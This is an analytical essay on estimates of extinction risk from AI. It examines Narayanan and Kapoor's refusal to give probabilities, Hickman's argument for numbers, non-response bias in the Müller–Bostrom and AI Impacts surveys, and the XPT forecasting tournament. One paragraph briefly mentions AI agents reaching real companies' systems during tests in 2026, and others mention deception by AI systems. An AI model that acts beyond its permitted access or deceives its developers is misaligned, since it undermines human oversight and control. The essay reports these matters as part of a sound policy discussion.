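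Narayanan and Kapoor write that the expected harm from even a 1% risk of a catastrophe is so high that governments should consider "draconian measures such as stopping AI development". They intend this as a warning about what follows from accepting such numbers, but it suggests that they would find a well-founded 1% very alarming, and they are not very alarmed. They also say that if they agreed that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, in a sense that mattered, they would want a safe transition to be a global priority. So, at least in 2024, they were calm partly because they did not accept that timeline.

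In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared people are for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track." That is fairly reassuring, though it is about preparation, and a risk can be low because people are preparing for it.

A reader forced to guess might reasonably put Narayanan and Kapoor below 1%, based almost entirely on these remarks. Their declining to give a number adds little evidence, since people who take the risk seriously also object to giving one. Nanda declined too, and he works on making AI safer. Yudkowsky wants people to stop using p(doom), yet he expects everyone to die. No one should record the guess as Narayanan and Kapoor's own estimate, because they haven't given one, whereas LeCun has given a near-zero figure.

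### Who has to prove the case?

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible". The commenter who asked how they could know that restrictions raise the risk also objected to this. If nobody knows the risk, the commenter wrote, shouldn't governments also make sure that their policies would help if it is high?

If the risk could be anything from 0.01% to 10%, a program to screen orders for synthetic DNA is worthwhile even at 0.01%, because it also protects people from ordinary terrorists. That doesn't show it would be nearly enough if the risk were 10%. A government that only checks whether its policies are worthwhile at a negligible risk has in effect planned for the low estimate, even if it never endorsed that estimate.

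Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on the people who want restrictions, because the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Opponents of a restrictive law therefore don't have to prove that the risk is low.

Under a similar rule in criminal trials, a juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still vote to acquit, so a vote to acquit doesn't mean the juror thinks the defendant is probably innocent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are applying a rule like this, their opposition to restrictions shows only that they think the evidence falls short of their standard for restricting people, and doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

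The rule itself is open to dispute. A licensing law imposes requirements on companies that never agreed to them, but a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on everybody else, and reasonable people could reject that too. Most countries put the burden of proof for medicines on the manufacturer, who has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. But drug regulators can ask for clinical trials, and no trial could show that AI will never cause extinction, so putting the burden of proof on AI developers could easily lead to a permanent ban. While the evidence is poor, which is likely to be for some time, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

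### Hickman's case for using numbers

Hickman thinks that governments should use probabilities even for events like human extinction from AI. She points out that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer language. Narayanan and Kapoor speak of a "negligible" risk, which readers may take to mean anything from 1% to one in a billion. Readers may also ask how much restrictions would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim they would, and what range they mean when they call for policies that suit "a range of possible estimates".

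Hickman also argues that changes in a forecast are informative. In December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. Newspaper readers, meanwhile, had to interpret headlines such as Al Jazeera's "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine", from February 9. The comparison is striking, but it is a single case that Hickman chose after the outcome was known. People could also check these forecasts within weeks, which they can't do with forecasts of extinction.

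Hickman imagines two people, one who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Then AI helps someone carry out a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. Hickman argues that the size of each change shows how much the attack surprised that person.

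The first person's numbers don't fit together, however. If there was a 1% chance of the attack, and extinction would be one in a thousand after it, the probability of extinction beforehand must have been at least

$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$$

That is one in 100,000, ten times the figure the person gave. Hickman calls the change tenfold, but it is a thousandfold, and a tenfold change would have been consistent. The slip helps her case in a way, because nobody could have found it if the two people had said "very unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely". Numbers let people check whether their beliefs are consistent, but not whether they are true, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

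The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hickman says that the details of p(doom) forecasts matter less to policymakers than the warning signs that forecasters identify, and asks what level of risk a policymaker would find unacceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use forecasts of AI milestones, such as its effects on the economy. They disagree mainly about whether to give any weight to the p(doom) estimate itself.

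### Acting without a probability

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, explains why they expect restrictions to increase the risk. They think AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and that its effects will take decades to spread through the economy.

They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the risk is zero, not that it is unlikely. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the matter. They say a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects choices nobody has made yet.

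A speculative risk can be large under this definition. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the assumptions behind misalignment are right, and a 25% chance of extinction if they are, the probability of extinction from misalignment is 5%. The asteroid comparison may also be misleading, because astronomers could study YR4 without making an impact more likely, while some questions about advanced AI may have no answer until somebody builds it.

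Narayanan and Kapoor have reasons for doubting the danger. They expect companies to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a company would shut down and redesign a robot that broke the law to fetch paperclips quickly. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it. The incidents of summer 2026 count against this argument because the agents reached real companies' systems *during* tests. But people did notice and respond, which is partly consistent with it.

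Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restrictions focuses on "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. If only a few companies have the best models, many products depend on the same model and share its weaknesses. Outside researchers can't examine it properly, and defenders lose a tool that determined attackers may get anyway. These harms are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how large they are, and their argument is stronger for terrorism and cybercrime than for a system that nobody can control. They acknowledge that limiting access might help contain a superintelligence.

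They want governments to set aside probabilities and choose policies that people with very different values can accept, and that would do no harm if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. They also want governments to try to reduce the uncertainty by funding research on how criminals actually use AI and requiring companies to report failures. Above all they recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover. Much of what they propose, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, is easy to support at any p(doom).

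Some recommendations in *AI as Normal Technology* are harder to defend without a probability. These policies, such as encouraging the release of open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor still advise governments to pursue them, cautiously, and to be ready to change course. A policy that could do serious harm if they are wrong ought to fail their own test.

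The threshold calculation shows what the advice might imply. Suppose that open models are worth $1 trillion if AI is normal, and that they add one percentage point to the chance of extinction if an uncontrollable superintelligence is coming. With the same $8 quadrillion loss as before, the harm in the second case is $80 trillion. Someone who compares costs with benefits should support open models only if the probability *q* of the second case satisfies

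$$q < \frac{1}{1 + 80} \approx 1.2\%$$

The values are again illustrative, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. They could also say that open models make people safer in other ways. Still, this advice probably comes closer to revealing a low estimate than their refusal does, because they accept a possible increase in the danger for the sake of other benefits.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but concluded that the dangers could justify extraordinary regulation. In reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that a policy should face a higher bar if it takes effect before anyone has demonstrated the harm, restricts people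 who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule such policies out. They consider export controls on chips a modest step, and say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

Their practical objection is that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so limiting access gives a short delay that helps little unless governments use it to strengthen their defenses. They admit that governments mostly haven't. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly protected, and resilience depends on many agencies working together, which the US government does badly.

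Resilience also has a limit as a defense against extinction, because nobody recovers from it. Better hospitals and patched software may stop a smaller disaster from growing, and Narayanan and Kapoor include measures that act before any harm occurs. But the 2026 essay deals mainly with people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It gives little guidance on a system that escapes control, which is what many people with a high p(doom) fear most.

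Another critic, oliviahelens, writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but are answering the wrong question. She asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and thinks it might. A person can find this possibility serious enough to plan for without having any idea how likely it is.

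Other people start from the same ignorance and recommend different policies. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a strategy from the think tank RAND, which advises the United States to keep its options open because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. RAND recommends preparing society for disruption, which Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome, but also monitoring computing power at home and abroad, developing technology to verify international agreements, and making emergency plans. The legal research group LawAI calls its own version "radical optionality". A government that followed this advice could restrict AI quickly if it had to, without first settling on a probability.

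In his keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the idea of AI as normal technology "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and said people should take that possibility seriously. A month later, Narayanan and Kapoor published two case studies under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Even if they never give a number, anyone who wants to know whether they are becoming more worried can follow whether they still think AI agents can't do this research.

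## Who is missing from surveys of AI researchers?

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited about 550 people to fill in a short questionnaire on the future of AI. One was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his reply with his permission: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Dreyfus considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided because he thought all work in AI had failed, and he called the questionnaire a waste of time.

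Dreyfus never gave a probability of catastrophe from superintelligence, but his would almost certainly have been low. The published averages are probably a little higher than they would be if people like him had answered.

Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups. Two were attendees of conferences the pair had organized or hosted, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. The others were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and 100 of the most cited living authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom asked all four groups to suppose that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then had to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

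| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

People from the AGI conferences replied most often and gave the highest probability of catastrophe, so they pull up the overall mean. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, lowers it by about a third:

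$$\frac{88 \times 18 + 111 \times 24 + 250 \times 6 + 100 \times 8}{549} \approx 12\%$$

Even the 12% figure depends on assuming that the people who didn't reply think like the members of their group who did. That assumption can be very wrong, as it was for Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference.

Müller and Bostrom anticipated that people who doubted the survey's value might not respond, so their invitation asked people to take part "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They also picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the list of most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most cited list expected human-level machines earlier than their group did, and Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected a later arrival, though they stressed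 how small the sample was. They compared only the dates, not the probabilities of catastrophe. The 25 who still didn't respond are the most likely to share Dreyfus's view, and the three who did are a poor guide to what they think.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the year by which human-level machines would be 90% likely to exist, and 28 of the 170 ticked "never". They left these answers out of the averages, so the median of 2075 describes only the people who named a year. Counting "never" as later than any date would have made the median later.

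Other people responded but objected in the comments, so those who gave numbers did not necessarily think they meant much. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* collects these objections. Mate Toth thought progress was too non-linear to predict, so he found the questions "kind of meaningless". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that the questions "invite us not to think carefully". Tom Ziemke found it odd that people who don't believe in such machines had to assume they will exist, and asked how anyone could interpret the answers.

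### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The best-known surveys of AI researchers are the ESPAI series, whose latest results are from the 2024 round. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It also calls the survey the largest at the time, although AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

The 2023 survey is better for finding out who is missing, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) describes in detail who answered what. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her team tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes and sent at least four reminders. About 15% of the people they reached took part.

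Every participant got a question much like Müller and Bostrom's, with instructions to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The survey's definition of such intelligence is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, because it requires machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than people.

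Near the end of the survey, each participant also got one of three questions about extinction. The basic question was how likely "future AI advances" are to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of power for humanity. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic question.

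| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment (basic version) | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the basic version, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

### Non-response, skipped questions and random assignment

Of the 738 researchers who took part in the 2022 survey, 149 answered the basic extinction question. Most of the others never saw it, because AI Impacts keeps its surveys short by giving each participant a random selection of the questions. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. So at most about 165 people (149 divided by 0.9) saw the extinction question, and at most about 16 of them skipped it.

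Item non-response means that a participant saw a question and chose to skip it, so it doesn't include people who were never shown the question. The people randomly assigned a question are a fair sample of everyone who reached that point in the survey, so random assignment makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. Non-response, in which an invited person doesn't take part at all, can bias the result badly.

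The following table accounts for all 18,459 people with working addresses in 2023:

| What the person did | People |
|---|---|
| Answered the basic extinction question | 1,321 |
| Answered one of the other two versions | 1,316 |
| Took part but gave no usable answer to any version | 141 |
| Opened the survey and answered nothing | 492 |
| Never opened the survey | 15,189 |

Only the 141, who make up 5% of participants, could have skipped the extinction question, and some of them had left before they reached it. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025, calculates a pessimistic case in which the people who dropped out or skipped the question were the least worried of all. The median answer would still be 5%, because so many answers were exactly 5%.

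This defense is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of participants finished, against 95% in 2023. Random assignment doesn't explain why the 202 people who didn't finish left, and some may have disliked the questions. Between the two surveys, the share of participants who gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. Unconcerned people quitting the 2022 survey early could explain the drop, but researchers may also have changed their minds. The wider range of venues in 2023 probably isn't the reason, since people from the two original venues answered much like the rest.

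### Why some researchers stayed away

The largest missing group is the 85% who didn't take part, and a few of them have explained why. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he felt many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For example, respondents to some questions had to assume that someone will build high-level machine intelligence, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He liked some of the questions but would rather people fund a careful analysis of each risk than collect guesses.

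The 2023 survey has no answer from Dietterich, but he had answered Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire a decade earlier. In his comment, he wrote that the main danger might be machines that manipulate people, but that this would require several machines with different owners to collude, which he doubted would happen. He was clearly willing to think about the risk, and he seems to have considered it fairly low at the time.

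Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that this kind of survey attracts junior people, who get less email, and people who are keen to have their voices heard. She also pointed out that AI Impacts doesn't draw on the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish only at those conferences receive no invitation, so their absence doesn't lower the response rate.

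Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasizes "baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how extinction would happen. Unless he skipped the question, the results still include his estimate of the probability of extinction.

### Grace's reply

In the FAQ, Grace argues that opinions about extinction probably had little effect on who took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. But it named some of the organizers and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed more about the topic. In 2022 she tried different logos and affiliations on the invitations, including those of organizations known for worrying about AI, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. She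 notes that this wasn't a careful experiment.

Her team also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invited person, which fits Mitchell's suspicion about junior people.

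These gaps are sizable, but they bias the results only if the underrepresented groups hold different views, and mostly they don't seem to. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. Among participants with at least 1,000 citations, 59% put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all participants. The share was somewhat lower, 48%, among researchers with 20 or more years in their field. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and gave a higher median, 10%, so including more of them would raise the overall figure.

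Grace's best evidence is against the opposite suspicion, that worried people were especially likely to take the survey. Only about 10% of participants said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as for all participants together, so the overall median doesn't depend on the most interested participants. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. Also, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, so participants don't seem to be mostly activists.

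One table in Grace and colleagues' paper has a much bigger difference, which looks like the result of an error. In that table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. But the first group's median for the same outcome is 5% in another table, which would be impossible if 71% of them had given over 10%. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the 38% for all participants.

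### Which refusals could these checks detect?

Comparing respondents with non-respondents can show whether too few senior academics took part, but not whether those who did differ in opinion from those who didn't. If Dietterich declines and another highly cited American professor accepts, the sample looks balanced even if only one of them thinks the question makes sense.

The low number of skipped questions is more informative, but it can also miss researchers who object to giving a probability. Participants could skip every question but one, apparently the one about long-run outcomes. A researcher who believes that nobody can put a probability on an extremely bad outcome had to enter one anyway or leave the survey. Those who left without answering anything were counted among the 492, and those who entered a probability were counted as ordinary respondents. The question's 100% response rate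 therefore doesn't show that nobody objected to it.

The data-cleaning rules would also have removed an explicit refusal. The team generally deleted answers in words to questions that called for a number, unless the meaning was clear. They kept "never" as an answer to questions about dates by recording it as 100 million years, which treats a firm opinion more fairly than Müller and Bostrom did. But "nobody can know this" has no numerical equivalent. For the extinction questions, the team reports excluding only two answers, both numbers below 0 or above 100, so apparently nobody typed a refusal, if the form allowed it.

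How well the checks work therefore depends on why a person refuses. Nanda, who keeps his estimate private, might well answer an anonymous survey. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view could skip the extinction question and answer most of the others, and the 141 put an upper limit on how many people did so. Someone like Dreyfus, who rejects the whole exercise, would not open the survey, and the data cannot distinguish that person from a researcher who missed it for an unrelated reason.

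In 2024 AI Impacts added a link to its survey invitation that let people give a reason for not taking part, but only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it. Two of the 12 said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One mentioned campaigns to slow AI down, and the other mentioned long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace suggests that opinions might explain why something like 10% of non-respondents didn't take part, though she thinks this unlikely and says that even then the effect would be small.

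Her claim is easy to test. In 2023, 57.8% of participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%. Suppose that a share *x* of all the people invited stayed away because of their opinions, and that every one of them would have answered below 5%. If the other non-respondents think like the participants, the share of all invited people at 5% or above is

$$0.578 \times (1 - x)$$

Non-respondents are 85% of the people invited, so if 10% of them stayed away for this reason, *x* is 8.5%. The result is then 53%, so the median stays at 5% or above, and Grace is right. If the rate is instead 2 in 12, as in her very small poll, *x* is about 14% and the result is just under 50%, so the median falls below 5%.

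Twelve replies are too few to show which figure is closer. Assuming that all of these people would have answered below 5% is also extreme, since people who expect catastrophe, such as Yudkowsky, dislike the question too. But the widely quoted finding that the typical AI researcher gives at least a 5% chance of something like extinction is less robust than a sample of 2,778 suggests. It is much safer to say that many AI researchers don't consider the risk negligible, because over a thousand published researchers gave 10% or more, regardless of what those who didn't take part would have said.

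### Do the answers reflect stable beliefs?

The answers to the three extinction questions don't look consistent. The median was 10% for extinction caused by an inability to control AI, but 5% for the basic version, which covers extinction caused by AI in any way.

The apparent contradiction between the two medians mostly reflects people's preference for round numbers. Many participants answer 5% or 10%, and few choose anything in between. In the basic version, 47% gave at least 10%, so the median was 5%. In the version about control, 51% did, so the median was 10%. With samples of these sizes, a difference of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. When the question had a 100-year deadline, the share giving at least 10% fell to 41%, as it should.

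The format of a question made a bigger difference. The mean probability was 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for the basic extinction question. The first figure should have been at least as high as the second, because extinction and permanent disempowerment both seem extremely bad, and the question about extremely bad outcomes also told people to assume that very advanced machines would arrive. Everyone who answered an extinction question had already answered that one, so the gap doesn't come from surveying two separate groups. The most likely explanation is that people consider other possibilities when they divide 100% among five outcomes, but focus on extinction when asked about it alone.

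Questions about dates produced still larger effects. Some participants gave the probability that machines would outperform people at every task within a certain number of years, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. Others gave the number of years until the probability reached 50%, and their forecast was 17 years. The forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task but 2116 for every occupation, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

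The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the group is stable, but individual researchers might still give a different answer the following week. Some participants said they couldn't remember ever thinking about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and they presumably made up their probability on the spot. People who say that no meaningful number exists can fairly cite this as evidence.

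An answer of 5% isn't evidence that the respondent really believes the risk is close to zero. Mentioning the odds of death by lightning made college graduates lower their estimates enormously, as described earlier, but AI Impacts points out that someone who means one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. It would also be strange if people who answered 5% meant almost zero while the many who answered 10% or more meant what they said.

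AI Impacts is more worried that readers will take the figures to mean literal extinction. Several participants wrote in other outcomes, and Grace's impression from conversations is that AI researchers are often more concerned about those. She doesn't claim that the numbers are reliable forecasts, but she argues that they are worth collecting because people used to say nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, and even rough guesses are enough to disprove that.

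### Surveys that don't ask for a probability

Researchers who won't give a probability can still answer other questions. In 1973 the AI pioneer Donald Michie reported on a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which included a question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial". Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

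Severin Field took a similar approach in 2025 by asking AI experts how far they agreed with a series of statements. Of the 111 respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Narayanan and Kapoor could respond to a statement like that without dropping their objection to giving probabilities. But people can agree with it for very different reasons. One researcher might think a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is worth worrying about, while another might think the chance is 50%. Changing the question also doesn't get answers from people who ignore surveys. Field's response rate was about 10%, and about 5% among computational linguists.

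Researchers can also answer questions about policy without giving a p(doom). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The two questions differ too much to show how far opinion has moved.

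Some surveys draw on groups that include few unconcerned researchers. In February 2026 the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk, surveyed its participants. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. People usually join this field because they already think the danger is serious, so hardly anyone with LeCun's views would have been there to lower the median. The survey that produced the 5% figure in 2023 asked different people, so the difference between the two figures is not good evidence that AI researchers became more worried.

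## Who is missing from forecasting tournaments and expert panels?

AI Impacts asked researchers for about 16 minutes of their time, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) required four months, from June to October 2022. Participants forecast dozens of events, defended their numbers in writing and argued about them with strangers. Researchers who think a probability of extinction is meaningless had little reason to apply, and any who did would have had to give one.

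### Joining the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change and biological risks by writing to academic labs, companies and think tanks and asking its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and the application form asked for their views on existential risk. Two analysts separately judged whether each applicant was an expert, based on publications and work history, and a third person helped settle disagreements. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, calls the group "in many ways a convenience sample", meaning it consists of whoever was willing to take part.

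The experts who took part were unusual. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and many of them worry about AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suspects that the two groups also differ in personality, because superforecasters already enter tournaments for fun, while an expert who spends months arguing about the end of the world is probably more open than most people to strange ideas. Nobody seems to have tested this. The commenter suggested recruiting academics from unrelated fields and checking whether those who sign up also give high estimates.

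Superforecasters earned their title by assigning probabilities to many questions, so few of them can object to the practice in principle. The people who refuse are therefore missing mainly from the expert group, which affects any comparison between the two.

Published accounts differ on the sizes of the groups. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while another post by the institute gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second version must be right, because Hadshar's table lists answers from 88 superforecasters. About 30 of the 80 experts specialized in AI.

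### Stages, rewards and dropouts

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams of either superforecasters or experts and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth, each team reviewed the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning throughout and wrote over five million words.

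For short-range questions, the institute set aside money for accuracy bonuses to be paid in 2024 and 2030. For long-range questions, it asked participants for their own estimates without a reward, and rewarded them for predicting the groups' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. The request for a personal estimate was the obstacle for anyone who believes that extinction cannot be assigned a probability. Such a person could still have honestly predicted a group's median, because the organizers can look it up.

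Participants could skip many of the short-range questions, but Karger says that everyone had to answer the ones about extinction and catastrophe. Consistent with this, 88 of the 89 superforecasters gave a probability of extinction from AI. Thirty AI experts gave a probability that AI would kill over 10% of humanity, and 29 gave one for extinction. The missing answers could be refusals or oversights.

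Far more people left before the end, with dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters (roughly 17 people) and 51% for experts (roughly 41). Their early forecasts evidently still count in the results, since the table has 88 superforecasters and only about 72 stayed to the end. So the dropouts distort the medians much less than they distort the XPT's findings on whether debate changes minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much.

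Participants who later described losing motivation blamed the workload. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. None mentioned objecting to probabilities. But only a handful of people commented, and an expert who left because the exercise seemed pointless would be less likely to comment. For later studies, Karger decided to send experts a survey instead of asking them to argue online for months. A survey should keep more experts from dropping out, but it won't attract anyone who objects to the questions.

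### The estimates for AI

The XPT defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of over 10% of humanity within five years. These were the median probabilities that AI would cause each:

| Event | Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
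| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

The two groups' forecasts overlapped a lot, which the medians don't show. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a lower probability than the median superforecaster did. The superforecasters' upper quartile was 1%, so at least three-quarters of them gave a lower probability than the median AI expert did.

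Medians and quartiles don't show how many people entered exactly zero, but they limit how many could have. The AI experts' lower quartile for 2100 was 0.25%, so no more than about seven of the 29 can have entered zero. Fewer than half of the superforecasters can have done so. Their median for 2030 is one in a million, which means many of them entered a very small number where someone less used to forecasting might have entered zero.

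Participants who had no number in mind could easily borrow one from the background material on AI risk. According to a commenter under Hadshar's post, it listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who gave 22%, thought many others had treated a well-known 10% estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord as the highest respectable answer and stayed below it. This may have affected some of the experts, but it can't have affected everyone, since the superforecasters had the same material and their median was 13 times lower than 5%.

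The definition of extinction also kept the estimates down. Several teams pointed out that an AI would have to hunt down people in places like the Sahara and Papua New Guinea, who pose no threat to it. One team estimated that about 10,000 people live in uncontacted tribes, twice the threshold for extinction. A forecaster who reasons like this could give extinction a tiny probability while expecting almost everybody to die.

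In surveys before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide money and researchers' time among different risks, which doesn't require stating a probability. Both groups gave AI the largest share on every question except one in the final survey, when superforecasters dividing $50 billion gave the most to nuclear war. So even people who put the probability of extinction from AI well below 1% thought it deserved more attention.

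A follow-up project brought together people worried about AI and people skeptical of the danger. The skeptics put the risk by 2100 at around 0.1%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including the death of half of humanity, they gave 30% and the worried group gave 40%. The two groups seem to have disagreed mostly about timing, so the skeptics' low estimate for this century is weak evidence that they think AI is safe.

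### Did anyone object in writing?

Each team summarized its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes these summaries at length. In the quoted passages, no team argues that the question has no answer, though a few come close. One team wrote that predicting a scientific breakthrough is "extremely difficult". Another, citing "extreme uncertainty in the field and lack of real experts", recommended giving less weight to people who expect human-level AI soon. A third warned that forecasters tend to underrate humanity's defenses in "highly uncertain scenarios without a base rate".

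Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same complaints as the tournament teams, but conclude that nobody can justify a probability. The teams had to give one, and they mostly treated the lack of evidence as a reason to lower it. Lowering it needs a separate argument, because a lack of evidence is as consistent with a large risk as with a small one.

Hadshar sorts the arguments into those for and against a high risk. An objection to the whole exercise might not have fitted under either heading, so its absence from the quotations is only weak evidence that nobody objected.

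Some participants put little thought into their numbers. One recalled a teammate who said that human extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right. Karger, who read the discussions as they went on, found some of them excellent, but others reminded him of "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

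### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

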